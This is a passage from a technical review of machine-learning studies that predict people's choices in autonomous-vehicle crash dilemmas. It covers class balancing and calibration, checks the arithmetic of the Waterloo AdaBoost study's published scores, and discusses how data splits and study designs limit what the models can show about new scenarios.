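| 8% for everyone | 0.50 | 0.074 | 0.279 |
| 25% for novices, 3.75% for others | 0.73 | 0.066 | 0.240 |
| 79% for novices, 31% for others (balanced) | 0.73 | 0.185 | 0.568 |

The balanced model ranks people as well as the original one, but its probabilities are much worse than predicting 8% for everyone. In the benchmark by Intharah and colleagues, SMOTE worsened the Brier score in 470 of 636 comparisons. In the clinical data from Andersen and colleagues, balancing worsened the score by 0.029 to 0.080.

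The damage varies with the resampling method. In *The Hidden Cost of Resampling*, Liu (2026) tested tree ensembles on five datasets and measured the average gap between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. SMOTE widened this gap by only 0.009. Undersampling widened it from 0.008 to 0.395 on a dataset with 70 common cases for every rare one. Liu attributes this increase largely to how little training data remained.

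#### Repairing the probabilities

*Understanding random resampling techniques for class imbalance correction* (Piccininni et al., 2024) proposes a formula for converting probabilities back after random oversampling or undersampling. According to Liu, this kind of correction does not work for SMOTE, which changes the features of the rare class as well as its size. The alternative is recalibration, which fits a second, simple model to map the first model's probabilities to observed frequencies. Liu found that recalibration reduced the gap by up to 66% and lowered AUC by only 0.002. However, recalibration did not always correct the miscalibration in the simulations reported in *The Harms of Class Imbalance Corrections for Machine Learning Based Prediction Models* (Carriero et al., 2025).

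Even successful recalibration may only undo the harm done by SMOTE. *External validation of machine learning models for predicting prehospital delay* reports on models that predict which stroke patients will reach hospital late. A logistic regression had a Brier score of 0.122 without SMOTE, 0.180 with it, and 0.123 after the SMOTE model was recalibrated.

### Slips, misreadings and dissent

All these remedies assume that the rare choices are worth learning. Some people who stay in their lane have considered the dilemma and object to steering into anyone. Others have misread the scene or pressed the wrong key, and if the experiment records non-responses as "stayed", some have made no choice.

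Suppose that 97 of the 100 people want to change lanes and three want to stay, but everyone has a 5% chance of pressing the wrong key. About five of the 97 will stay by mistake, so about five of the eight "stayed" labels are mistakes, compared with almost none of the "changed lane" labels. Class weights increase the mistakes' share of the total training weight from 5% to 31%. They also increase the weight of the three people who want to stay, but the labels don't distinguish these people from those who pressed the wrong key. If novices are more likely to press the wrong key, the model in the example may have learned to predict who makes mistakes rather than who objects to changing lanes.

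Researchers can distinguish slips from stable dissent by asking people the same question again. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked participants which of two patients should receive a kidney, and repeated some of the pairs over ten sessions. In their second study, they analysed 52 people's answers. Three of the repeated pairs were nearly unanimous, with 0.3% to 0.8% of answers favouring the less popular patient.

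In these pairs, participants departed from their own usual answer 0.4% to 1.0% of the time, which is enough to account for all the rare answers. Even one participant who always chose the less popular patient would have produced about 1% to 2% of the answers. There was therefore probably no consistent dissenter for a classifier to identify.

For the three pairs that divided participants, by contrast, most of the disagreement was stable. The less popular patient received 28% to 47% of the answers, but people departed from their usual answer only 12% to 14% of the time. These departures don't look like hasty clicks, because people took longer over them than over their usual answers. People were also less consistent when their other answers implied that the two patients had similar priority, and they went back in fewer than 2% of trials when a window asked them to confirm their choice. Some minority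 answers may therefore come from indecision rather than from slips or considered dissent.

It is unclear where a crash dilemma with a 92% base rate falls between these extremes. Boerstler and colleagues cite earlier research in which 8% to 20% of participants changed their answer when asked again about dilemmas that involved sacrificing some people to save others. If everyone in the example had the same 8% chance of staying, 2 × 0.92 × 0.08, or about 15%, would choose differently the second time. That is within the reported range, so a minority of eight in 100 could consist entirely of people who would usually change lanes.

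### Predicting shares instead of labels

A model can predict what share of people will choose each option, which avoids having to guess who belongs to the minority. The shares also preserve information that a majority label discards. If 92% of people change lanes in one scenario and 52% in another, the majority label is "changed lane" in both, although people nearly agree in the first and are divided in the second.

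The Brier score and log loss suit this task because a model gets the best expected score by predicting the true share. For the Brier score, suppose that a share p of people stay and the model predicts q. The expected score is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

The second term depends only on how divided people are. The first is zero only when q equals p, so any exaggeration makes the score worse. Statisticians call such a score strictly proper. Accuracy is not strictly proper. If 92 people change lanes and eight stay, every q below one half gives the same accuracy, 0.92. Log loss is strictly proper too, but it penalises overconfidence more heavily. If a model assigns a probability of 1% to a choice that someone then makes, the loss for that person is 4.6, and if it assigns 0%, the loss is infinite.

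Logistic regression estimates the share of people who choose each option, even when each scenario has only one or two answers, as in the Moral Machine data. It can do this because finding the weights that make the recorded choices most probable is the same as minimising log loss. Researchers lose these estimates when they apply a threshold and report only the labels.

When many people answer the same scenario, researchers can also compare the predicted and observed shares directly. *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* (2026) uses a version of the Brier score that sums the squared differences over all options. In a two-option scenario, if the model predicts that 10% will stay and 8% do, the score is 0.02² + 0.02², or 0.0008. *Same Target, Different Basins* (2026) reports that training on majority votes gives substantially worse proper scores than training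 on the full distribution of answers.

*Distributions In, Distributions Out* (2025) argues that collapsing people's answers into one label forces a model to express false confidence. Its examples include ambiguous photographs of animals that are in fact either cats or dogs. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) connects majority voting with the assumption that a correct answer exists and that voting can recover it. That assumption is harder to defend for a crash dilemma, where researchers may want to study the disagreement itself.

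Observed shares still include slips, where people press the wrong key, but researchers can correct for them if they know the slip rate. If 8% of people stay and everyone presses the wrong key 5% of the time, the share who want to stay is (0.08 − 0.05) / (1 − 2 × 0.05), or about 3%. Somebody must also decide how a vehicle should act on a predicted share. Others can then inspect that decision, whereas with class weights, part of it is hidden in the training.

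### What to report

Of the 110 studies that Intharah and colleagues examined in full, 92 reported accuracy but only two assessed calibration. A study of crash dilemmas should report at least the following for each scenario:

- The number of people who made each choice, separately for the training and test data.
- The constant classifier's result on every score that the study uses. If the study reports precision, it should also specify the value used when a model never predicts a class.
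- The confusion matrix, the table of actual and predicted choices, as counts and not just percentages. Readers can use it to calculate the other threshold-based scores and check the published ones.
- An interval for the rare class's recall. The model in the example found five of the eight people who stayed, or 63%, but the 95% interval runs from about 31% to 86%. Narrowing it to 10 points either way would take about 90 people who stayed, and therefore more than 1,100 participants at this base rate.
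- The Brier score or log loss, next to the result of predicting the training data's overall share for everyone. With enough rare cases, researchers should add the calibration intercept and the calibration slope, which is below 1 when predictions are too extreme. They should also state whether they balanced the training data and whether they recalibrated the model afterwards.

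## Checking the published scores of the Waterloo study

In *Classification of Moral Decision Making in Autonomous Driving*, the Waterloo researchers conclude that AdaBoost clearly outperforms logistic regression at predicting their participants' choices. Across the 12 scenarios, they report AUC values of 0.82 to 0.96 for AdaBoost and 0.49 to 0.85 for logistic regression. They also tried three other boosting algorithms (XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost), but say only that these performed similarly.

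The article's two tables give accuracy, precision, recall, F1 and mean squared error for 15 rows, one for each of the 12 scenarios and one "aggregated" row for each time to collision. The text also gives counts from some of the confusion matrices. These figures constrain one another, so anyone can check them by arithmetic without the raw data. Most of the complete matrices add up to 62 people, about 30% of the 204 participants, so 62 is a reasonable guess for the size of the test set.

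### A regression that gives everyone the same answer

The logistic regression has a recall of 0.50 in 12 of the 15 rows, the score of a constant classifier. If that is what it was, its accuracy determines its other scores. This table compares the printed scores with those of a constant classifier tested on 62 people, using the software option that counts an undefined precision as 1:

| Row | Accuracy | Precision, printed | Precision, constant | F1, printed | F1, constant |
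|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0-5), 1 second | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| (5-0), 2 seconds | 0.52 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| (5-1), 2 seconds | 0.47 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| (5-1), 3 seconds | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Aggregated, 3 seconds | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| (1-5), 1 second | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.92 | 0.45 | 0.46 |
| (0-5), 2 seconds | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.92 | 0.46 | 0.46 |
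| (1-5), 2 seconds | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| Aggregated, 1 second | 0.85 | 0.88 | 0.93 | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| Aggregated, 2 seconds | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.94 | 0.47 | 0.47 |

The first five rows match exactly. The other five match on F1 to within 0.01, but their printed precision is too low. A model that predicts both labels doesn't explain the low precision either, because if its average recall is 0.50, its predictions are unrelated to the true labels and its average precision must also be about 0.50.

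The researchers interpret these scores as high precision with low recall, and say in the abstract that the regression struggled to identify cases "requiring intervention". But in the one-second (0-5) scenario, a classifier that always predicts "changed lane" identifies every intervention and misses only the people who did nothing. Its high precision comes from the software option.

In the remaining two rows with a recall of 0.50, the accuracy and mean squared error are inconsistent. When predictions and labels are all 0 or 1, every mistake has a squared error of 1, so the mean squared error is one minus the accuracy. This holds in the other 13 rows and throughout the AdaBoost table. But the three-second (0-5) row has an accuracy of 0.81 and a mean squared error of 0.05, and the three-second (1-5) row has 0.75 and 0.02.

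The other scores mostly support the squared errors. A constant classifier with error rates of 0.05 and 0.02 would have the printed F1 scores of 0.49 and 0.50, whereas accuracies of 0.81 and 0.75 would give 0.45 and 0.43. Also, no number of correct predictions out of 62 gives an accuracy that rounds to 0.75. However, the text mentions four false positives in the three-second (0-5) scenario, and four errors in 62 would already give a squared error of 0.06. The printed precisions of 0.79 and 0.70 fit neither the squared errors nor the accuracies.

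### How much AdaBoost adds

In most rows the regression is effectively a constant classifier, so AdaBoost should be compared with the constant classifier. In the one-second (0-5) scenario, AdaBoost's accuracy is 0.95 and the constant classifier's is 0.92, a difference of two people out of 62. AdaBoost's accuracy is also 0.03 higher in the two-second (1-5) scenario, and about 0.10 higher in the one-second (1-5) and two-second (0-5) scenarios.

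In the three-second (1-5) scenario, the gain is either 0.23 or zero, depending on which of the regression's contradictory figures is right. If the squared error is right, 61 of the 62 people made the same choice. AdaBoost's AUC of 0.96, the best in the article, would then depend on how the model ranked the one person who chose differently.

The large and consistent gains are in (5-0) and (5-1), where participants seem to have divided fairly evenly. AdaBoost's accuracy there is 0.82 to 0.88, roughly 0.3 above the constant classifier's. But AdaBoost's other scores are incompatible with an even division. When equal numbers of people choose each option, accuracy equals average recall, because both give the two groups equal weight. The regression's scores imply an equal division in the three-second (5-1) scenario, so AdaBoost's average recall there should match its accuracy of 0.83, but the published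 figure is 0.77.

In the one-second (0-5) scenario, the regression's scores imply that five of the 62 people made the rarer choice. If that is right and AdaBoost made three mistakes, its average recall could only be 0.70, 0.79, 0.88 or 0.97, but the printed value is 0.86. All of AdaBoost's scores in this row fit if 11 people made the rarer choice and the model identified eight of them, with no false alarms.

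The same method works for the other scenarios. For each one, it is possible to look for the division of choices that reproduces AdaBoost's accuracy, precision, recall and F1 together. Because the article rounds its scores, the results in the last column could be off by three or four percentage points:

| Scenario | AdaBoost's accuracy | More common choice, from the regression's scores | More common choice, from AdaBoost's scores |
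|---|---|---|---|
| (0-5), 1 second | 0.95 | 92% | 82% |
| (1-5), 1 second | 0.93 | 84% | 80% |
| (5-0), 1 second | 0.85 | 56% | 73% |
| (5-1), 1 second | 0.86 | about 57% | 73% |
| (0-5), 2 seconds | 0.94 | 84% | 82% |
| (1-5), 2 seconds | 0.93 | 90% | 80% |
| (5-0), 2 seconds | 0.87 | 52% | 74% |
| (5-1), 2 seconds | 0.88 | 53% | 75% |
| (0-5), 3 seconds | 0.96 | 95% or 81% | 85% |
| (1-5), 3 seconds | 0.98 | 98% or 75% | 92% |
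| (5-0), 3 seconds | 0.82 | 50% to 60% | 69% |
| (5-1), 3 seconds | 0.83 | 50% | 70% |

If the researchers had tested both models on the same people, the last two columns would agree. Different random samples could explain a gap in one or two scenarios, but they are a less convincing explanation for gaps in all six (5-0) and (5-1) scenarios, where AdaBoost's scores always imply the more lopsided division.

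AdaBoost's gain depends on the choice of column. If it is measured against the division that AdaBoost's own scores imply, the gain is 0.11 to 0.13 in 11 of the scenarios and 0.06 in the other. Gains of this size would still be a real improvement, but less than half the apparent gains in (5-0) and (5-1).

### Whether age and gender could produce the gain

Of the features the researchers say they set out to use, only age group and gender differ between people within one scenario. In the two-second (5-1) scenario, AdaBoost's accuracy is 0.88, while the regression's scores imply that participants split 53% to 47%. If age alone produced this accuracy, the share who changed lanes would have to differ by 76 percentage points between the two equal-sized age groups, for example 85% in one and 9% in the other.

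The regression would easily have detected such a large difference, yet it gave everyone the same prediction. Singh and colleagues' companion article on older drivers should also have reported the difference, but its abstract gives no rates by age.

If the choices split 75% to 25%, as AdaBoost's scores imply, age alone could not improve the predictions. Even if every younger participant made the more common choice, half of the older ones would have made it too, so predicting it for everyone would still be the best rule.

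The AUC values are just as hard to explain. AdaBoost's AUC in the one-second (0-5) scenario is 0.93. If 8% of the 204 participants stayed in their lane, that is about 16 people. If all 16 were among the 38 young men, the smallest of the four groups, a model that ranked young men as the most likely to stay would have an AUC of 0.94. Age group and gender could therefore produce the reported figure only if nearly everyone who stayed was a young man. A regression could easily represent that pattern, but the study's regression had an AUC of 0.75.

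AdaBoost therefore probably had additional features, such as exact ages, questionnaire answers or a column that reveals the choice, or its scores are wrong.

### Confusion matrices that do not match the tables

The text gives all four counts for six matrices. Dividing the correct predictions by the total should reproduce the accuracy in the tables, but it never does:

| Model and row | Correct | Wrong | Accuracy from the counts | Accuracy in the tables |
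|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regression, 1 second | 49 + 2 | 2 + 9 | 0.82 | 0.85 |
| Regression, 2 seconds | 52 + 3 | 3 + 6 | 0.86 | 0.89 |
| AdaBoost, 1 second | 20 + 30 | 5 + 7 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| AdaBoost, 2 seconds | 19 + 29 | 6 + 8 | 0.77 | 0.94 |
| AdaBoost, 3 seconds | 21 + 31 | 4 + 6 | 0.84 | 0.96 |
| AdaBoost, 3 seconds (0-5) | 25 + 32 | 3 + 3 | 0.90 | 0.96 |

The table and the matrices differ by two people or fewer for the regression, but for AdaBoost at one second, the table implies three mistakes and the matrix contains 12. Going by the matrices, the regression is slightly more accurate than AdaBoost at one second and clearly more accurate at two, which is the opposite of the article's conclusion.

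Accuracy is a poor basis for comparison here, though, because the matrices describe different populations. In the regression's one-second matrix, 58 of the 62 people made the choice the researchers call "utilitarian", or 51 if the researchers swapped false positives and false negatives. In AdaBoost's matrix for the same row, the number is 27, or 25 with the errors swapped. The utilitarian share is therefore between 82% and 94% in the regression's matrix and between 40% and 44% in AdaBoost's, so swapped errors cannot explain the difference.

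At least one of the regression's confusion matrices does agree with its table. For the one-second (5-0) scenario, the text reports 15 false negatives and eight false positives. Those 23 mistakes in 62 predictions match the printed accuracy of 0.63. Only one split of the correct predictions, 12 true positives and 27 true negatives, also reproduces the printed precision, recall and F1, so 27 people made the utilitarian choice and 35 did not.

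AdaBoost's three aggregated matrices all have this same 27-to-35 split. The researchers may have scored AdaBoost against the wrong labels, or the match may be a coincidence.

The aggregated rows are puzzling because the article does not define them. Pooling the choices from four scenarios would give 816 choices, and 30% of those is about 245, not 62. The aggregated accuracies are not averages either. AdaBoost's accuracies in the four one-second scenarios average 0.90, but its aggregated accuracy is 0.95, the same as the best of the four.

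The abstract also reports true positive rates of up to 96% for AdaBoost, but the highest rate in its complete confusion matrices is 25 out of 28, or 89%.

### Learning curves and two different models

The researchers plotted AdaBoost's accuracy over 100 rounds of training, which they call epochs. In the abstract, they say that these curves "confirmed robust learning without overfitting" and that validation accuracy approached 0.8. But in the body of the article, they report that training accuracy approached 1.0 while validation accuracy reached about 0.86, and they acknowledge that this gap suggests "a potential overfitting issue". In the conclusion, they again claim that the model generalises well without overfitting.

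Both accuracy curves also start at an odd value, about 0.2. AdaBoost's training accuracy cannot be that low, because if the first stump were right only 20% of the time, swapping its two labels would make it right 80% of the time, and the algorithm would choose that version.

A training accuracy near 1.0 is further evidence that AdaBoost used features other than age group and gender. With only those two, it could reach that accuracy only if nearly everyone in each of the four groups made the same choice. That is possible in a scenario where almost everyone agrees, but the article does not specify which scenario the curves describe.

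Both loss curves end at about 0.55, but the article doesn't name the loss function. If it is log loss, then for any scenario where at least 77% of people made the same choice, 0.55 is worse than the loss from predicting that share for everyone. The classifier could still have a high AUC, but this would matter to anyone who wanted to use its predicted probabilities.

The article is also unclear about which model produced the results. One passage describes 100 decision stumps. Another gives the best settings for all four boosting algorithms, including AdaBoost, as 1,000 trees up to six levels deep, each trained on half of the data. The second description may apply only to the other three algorithms. This matters because deep trees can learn interactions between features, which 100 stumps cannot, and can also memorise individual people if the features are detailed enough.

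### Possible explanations

Several kinds of mistake could produce some of these contradictions, and more than one may have occurred:

- The researchers may have balanced the classes before testing AdaBoost. That would explain why its matrices divide more evenly than the regression's, and could also have inflated its scores. The article does not mention resampling, however, and the totals are awkward. If 188 people changed lanes and 16 stayed, oversampling would produce 376 rows and a test set of about 113.
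- The tables may include predictions on the training data. AdaBoost's accuracies in the aggregated matrices, 0.77 to 0.84, are close to the validation accuracy in the abstract, while those in the tables lie between that and the training accuracy of nearly 1.0. This would not explain why the matrices for the two models contain such different people.
- The tables may average several rounds of cross-validation, while the matrices come from one split. Seven of AdaBoost's 15 accuracies, including 0.93 and 0.96, cannot come from a single test on 62 people. But if AdaBoost's true accuracy at one second were 0.95, 12 mistakes in 62 would be extraordinarily bad luck.
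- A leak could have made AdaBoost's predictions too good, but it would not make the tables and matrices disagree.
- Someone may have copied figures from the wrong file or mistyped them. This is the likeliest reason for the regression's contradictory three-second rows, where recall, F1 and squared error fit a constant classifier but accuracy and precision do not.

The researchers' caveats concern the gap between training and validation accuracy, which they suggest may reflect the small data set, the mental effort of rapid moral judgements, time pressure, or the order in which participants saw the videos. They recommend using a wider range of scenarios and participants, taking stronger measures against overfitting, and comparing the model's predictions with decisions made in a full-scale simulator. These proposals are sensible, but a larger data set would not correct a mismatch between a table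 and its confusion matrix.

The publisher's page for *Classification of Moral Decision Making in Autonomous Driving* shows no correction. Singh and colleagues single out Gaussian naive Bayes in the abstract of their 2025 follow-up and do not mention AdaBoost, so they neither confirm nor withdraw the earlier result there.

The researchers offer the classification data on request, and Singh and colleagues published data with the companion article. Counting the keypresses in either dataset would show which model's scores imply the correct split between choices, if either does. Checking AdaBoost itself would require the code, the exact table of inputs, and a list of the people in the test data with the model's prediction for each.

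## Testing whether learned choices carry over to new scenarios

The Waterloo experiment's 2,448 rows come from 204 people answering the same 12 scenarios, which contain only four arrangements of pedestrians. A model can learn a lot about people from such data but very little about scenarios. How researchers divide the rows into training and test data determines whether a score measures what the model learned about people or about scenarios.

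### What each split tests

The easiest way to split the data is to shuffle the rows and put a fifth of them in the test set. For each test row, the training data then contain about nine of that person's other 11 choices and about 162 other people's choices in the same scenario. The model therefore only has to reproduce what people did in that scenario. If its features identify individuals, as an exact age and a few questionnaire scores easily can, it may also learn what each person tends to do. If half of the participants pressed the key in every video and the other half never pressed it, a model that identified individuals would predict nearly every test row correctly, but only about half of new participants' choices.

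A grouped split by person prevents this by keeping all 12 of a person's rows together in either the training set or the test set. If the Waterloo researchers fitted a separate model for each scenario, as their tables suggest, no person could appear in both sets, because each person has only one row per scenario. But the number of pedestrians doesn't vary within a scenario, so a model trained on a single scenario can't learn its effect, and the model's score is no evidence about new scenarios.

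To test a model on new scenarios, researchers have to hold back every row of a scenario. In the Waterloo data even that is too lenient. If the two-second (1-5) video is in the test data while the one-second and three-second versions are in the training data, the model can repeat the choices people made with a second more or less. It is better to hold back a whole configuration, with all three times to collision, and repeat the test for each of the four configurations.

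| Test data | Shared with the training data | Claim that a good score supports |
|---|---|---|
| Random rows | People and scenarios | The model can fill gaps in this data set |
| Held-out people | Scenarios | It can predict similar people in these scenarios |
| Held-out configurations | People | It can predict these people with other groups of pedestrians |
| Held-out people and configurations | The way of asking | It can predict similar people with other groups of pedestrians |
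| A different experiment | Only the features | It can predict choices made under other conditions |

Holding out both people and configurations means discarding many rows. Researchers might train on 163 people and three configurations (1,467 rows) and test on the other 41 people and the remaining configuration (123 rows). They would have to discard the other 858 rows, which pair a training person with the test configuration or a test person with a training configuration.

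The margin of error also depends on whether researchers treat the predictions or the configurations as the sample. Suppose a model's accuracy in the four held-out configurations is 0.90, 0.85, 0.55 and 0.50, an average of 0.70. If researchers treat all 2,448 predictions as independent, the 95% interval is 0.68 to 0.72. If they treat the four configurations as the sample, the interval is 0.38 to the maximum of 1. Even the wider interval assumes that the configurations are a random sample of possible crashes, but the researchers picked them.

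### Three rules that the data cannot separate

A model can pass every test on the Waterloo data and still have learned the wrong rule. Here are three rules that a person, or a classifier, might follow:

| Rule | (0-5) | (1-5) | (5-0) | (5-1) | (4-3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm fewer people | change | change | stay | stay | stay |
| Leave, or keep out of, the lane with five people | change | change | stay | stay | no answer |
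| Change lane if two or more people are ahead | change | change | stay | stay | change |

The rules agree in all four Waterloo configurations, so they make the same prediction for every one of the 2,448 rows. Their accuracy, precision and recall are identical, however researchers split the data. But with four pedestrians in the left lane and three ahead, someone who wants to harm fewer people stays, and someone who reacts to two or more people ahead changes lane and hits four. The rule about five people gives no answer at all. (The real choices in (5-0) and (5-1) seem to have split about evenly, so none of the rules describes those participants well.)

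Adding two configurations would help distinguish between the rules, whereas recruiting another 10,000 participants would not. In (5-2), only the rule about two people ahead leads to a lane change, and in (6-5), only the rule about harming fewer people leads to staying in lane. Other rules would still fit all six configurations, so the aim is to rule out the ones that people might plausibly follow.

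The same problem affects models that predict shares. These three logistic regressions are invented, and each uses the pedestrians differently:

| Log-odds of changing lane | (0-5) | (1-5) | (5-0) | (5-1) | (4-3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 × (people ahead − people on the left) | 92% | 88% | 8% | 12% | 38% |
| People ahead − 2.5 | 92% | 92% | 8% | 18% | 62% |
| 2.5 − people on the left | 92% | 82% | 8% | 8% | 18% |

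They differ by at most ten percentage points in the original configurations but by 44 in (4-3). Accurate shares for (0-5) and (1-5) would help choose between them, but the Waterloo estimates are too rough.

Holding out a configuration exposes some bad rules. For example, the rule "change lane only if the left lane is empty" gives the same answers as the other rules in (0-5), (5-0) and (5-1), but fails in (1-5), where most participants seem to have changed lane.

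### Saying and doing

In the tests so far, participants all give their answers in the same way. A vehicle designer would also want to know whether choices made with a keyboard or in an interview match what people do when driving. Pradhan, Jeong and Ross (2019) tested this in *Is Driving Simulation a Viable Method for Examining Drivers' Ethical Choices?* with 16 drivers aged 30 to 55 in a full-size simulator. After at least ten uneventful minutes, a truck pulled out from behind an oncoming school bus into the driver's lane, and the brakes stopped working. The driver could continue into the truck, swerve right into barriers, or swerve left into the bus.

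Seven of the 16 drivers (44%) avoided the bus. All 16 then watched a video of the crash and named the most ethical response, and 11 (69%) named one that the researchers counted as sparing the bus. Only half of the drivers had done what they later recommended. The published test statistic implies that six drivers hit the bus but later said to spare it, while two did the reverse. This imbalance could easily be due to chance (p = 0.29).

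The low agreement is a bigger problem for anyone training a classifier. With these totals, about 48% of the drivers' answers would match their driving by chance alone. The answers were therefore almost useless for predicting what these drivers did, although a sample of 16 is far too small to be conclusive.

The drivers may not have acted against their principles. None of them described the crash as an ethical choice, and Pradhan and colleagues are unsure whether they had even noticed the school bus. The interview also allowed drivers to choose braking, although the brakes had failed in the simulator. Four said braking was the most ethical response, and the researchers counted this as sparing the bus. Without those four, seven of the remaining 12 (58%) chose to spare the bus, which is closer to what the drivers did in the simulator.

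People may also choose differently when they program a car than when they drive one. *Moral Judgements on the Actions of Self-Driving Cars and Human Drivers* (Kallioinen, Pershina and colleagues, 2019) describes an experiment by Luzuriaga and colleagues in which people who programmed a self-driving car were more willing to endanger its occupants to save pedestrians than people who drove in a simulator. In the paper's own virtual-reality and animation studies, participants judged human drivers and self-driving cars largely alike, but more strongly preferred that the self-driving car minimise harm. Training data on what drivers do, or should do, may therefore underestimate how often people want an autonomous vehicle to choose the option that harms fewer people.

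#### What more time did

*Decision Making in Driving Moral Dilemmas* reused the bus and truck with 31 students, who each met six versions. In three of them the truck pulled out from behind the bus, and in the other three the bus pulled out from behind the truck. The abstract concludes that more time to take in the scene led to more choices that harm fewer people, but the results are less tidy:

| Vehicles first appear | Truck pulls out | Bus pulls out | Both |
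|---|---|---|---|
| 4 seconds away | 65% | 23% | 44% |
| 5 seconds away | 84% | 65% | 74% |
| 7 seconds away | 90% | 32% | 61% |

The share rises from four seconds to five and then falls. The extra time also only gave people longer to look, because the vehicle always pulled out two seconds before impact.

Everyone met the six versions in the same order, which may explain the pattern better than time does. When the truck pulled out, the share of students who spared the bus rose from 65% in the first crash to 84% in the third and 90% in the sixth. When the bus pulled out, the share fell from 65% in the second crash to 32% in the fourth and 23% in the fifth. Both trends would appear if students increasingly drove straight on, because going straight spares the bus when the truck pulls out but hits it when the bus does. *Decision Making in Driving Moral Dilemmas* instead suggests that students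 may have cared less about a city bus with no visible passengers.

Whatever the reason, a classifier trained on one layout would have failed on the other. It could have learned from the crashes in which the truck pulled out that people spare the bus, but that prediction did worse than a coin toss when the bus pulled out. Splitting the rows randomly into training and test sets would have hidden this failure, because the training data would have included both layouts.

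### Dilemmas with and without cars

Psychologists have much more data on classic trolley problems than on crash dilemmas, so it would be convenient if people chose the same way in both. To compare them, Bruno, Sarlo and colleagues wrote 20 driving dilemmas to match 20 traditional ones (*Moral judgment, decision times and emotional salience of a new developed set*, 2022). In one traditional dilemma, a crane operator can let a steel beam fall on six workers or move it so that it kills two. In one driving dilemma, a driver can run over three workers or swerve onto a cycle path and kill a cyclist. Each of the 152 participants, mostly Italian students, read eight dilemmas of each kind and had unlimited time to choose.

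Participants chose the option that harmed fewer people in 80% of the traditional dilemmas and 89% of the driving ones. They also decided faster in the driving dilemmas, taking an average of 6.1 seconds compared with 8.3. Their ratings of how unpleasant and how upsetting the decisions felt were almost the same for both types.

Bruno and colleagues consider whether a dilemma's structure or its context explains such results. Swapping the crane for a car should change people's responses if context matters, but not if structure determines them. The researchers favour the structural explanation, mainly because the emotional ratings match, and suggest that driving scenarios are simply easier to imagine.

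The majority choice carried over well from the traditional dilemmas to the driving ones, but the share of participants making it changed. The share choosing to harm fewer people rose from 80% to 89%, which doubles the odds of that choice. Most of this change came from dilemmas in which the participant's own life was not at risk, where the share rose from 77% to 92%. A classifier trained on the traditional dilemmas would therefore overestimate disagreement about the driving ones. Both sets of dilemmas were written text, so the comparison does not test whether either predicts responses to a moving scene.

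Even the style of illustration can affect people's judgements. In *Moral Attribute Elicitation for Automated Vehicles*, Gros, Kester and colleagues (2025) showed participants the same traffic scenarios as black-and-white drawings or as colour 3D animations, and asked how relevant various considerations were to what the vehicle should do. With animations, participants gave more weight to physical damage and vulnerability, and less to preserving the car. The two formats differ in movement, colour, depth and background, so it is unclear which of these caused the shift.

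### Risk of injury instead of certain death

Most crash dilemmas present the outcome as certain, but a real vehicle could only estimate probabilities. De Melo, Marsella and Gratch (2021), in *Risk of Injury in Moral Dilemmas With Autonomous Vehicles*, therefore gave participants a percentage chance of serious injury or death. Participants programmed their own car for a tunnel in which it must hit either five pedestrians or a wall, which endangers only the driver. There were four experiments:

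| Participants | What varied | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 94 | The same risk for driver and pedestrians, from 10% to 90% | Fewer chose the wall as the risk rose |
| 276 | Separate risks for driver and pedestrians | Fewer chose the wall as the driver's risk rose, and more as the pedestrians' risk rose |
| 111 | The driver's risk, with participants setting the pedestrian risk at which the car should switch to the wall | The threshold rose with the driver's risk but stayed below it |
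| 200 | What earlier participants had supposedly chosen | People moved towards the reported choices |

The experiment with equal risks is awkward for the value-of-life model. The obvious way to adapt that model is to multiply each weight by the risk r:

probability of choosing the wall = 1 / (1 + e^−r(5P − D))

Here P is the weight of a pedestrian and D the weight of the driver. Most participants chose the wall, so 5P − D should be positive, and the probability of choosing the wall should rise with the risk, r. If 5P − D is 2, for example, the model predicts that 55% choose the wall at a risk of 10% and 86% at a risk of 90%. In the experiment, the share fell as the risk rose, so a model trained on dilemmas where death was certain, then scaled down for risk, would have predicted the wrong direction. Perhaps people will accept a small danger to themselves for strangers but not a large one.

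Risk also changes the meaning of the label. De Melo and colleagues call hitting the wall the "utilitarian" choice throughout, but acknowledge in a footnote that this is doubtful when the pedestrians' risk is low. If the driver faces a 90% risk of injury and each of the five pedestrians faces 10%, hitting the wall injures 0.9 people on average, whereas carrying on injures 0.5. Someone minimising expected injuries would choose the wall only when each pedestrian's risk exceeded a fifth of the driver's. A classifier trained on the "utilitarian" label would therefore group together people who minimise injuries and people who protect pedestrians whatever the risk to the driver.

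In the experiment on other people's choices, when the risk to everyone was 90%, some participants read that 85% of earlier participants had chosen the wall, and others read that 35% had. If such a message can shift people's choices, news coverage of a real crash could too, and a model trained before the coverage would be out of date.

### Everyday driving

In *Moral judgment in realistic traffic scenarios*, Cecchini, Brantley and Dubljević (2023) argue that researchers should move beyond trolley-like dilemmas altogether. Such dilemmas set rules against consequences and leave out the character and intentions of the person acting, which strongly affect how people judge others. They also leave out low-stakes decisions, which make up nearly all driving. The dilemmas are so implausible that some participants find them funny, so it is doubtful that the answers reflect how people think when they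 are being serious.

As an alternative, Cecchini and colleagues propose mundane scenes in virtual reality, analysed with the Agent-Deed-Consequence model. According to this model, people judge an act by combining their views of the agent's character, the deed and its outcome. Shipman (2023) writes in *Ditching the trolley problem* that algorithms based on this research would still need more testing to see how they perform.

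Pflanzer, Cecchini and colleagues first tested the model on written vignettes. In *Morality on the road* (2025), they analysed ratings from 274 people with at least a master's degree in philosophy. In the intersection scenario, a caring or abusive parent driving a child to school stops at a yellow light or speeds up, then arrives on time or has a minor accident. In the pet scenario, a compassionate or resentful son driving his disabled mother's cat to the vet obeys or ignores a stop sign, then arrives safely or causes an accident. Each participant read one of the eight versions of each scenario and rated the driver's conduct from 1 to 10.

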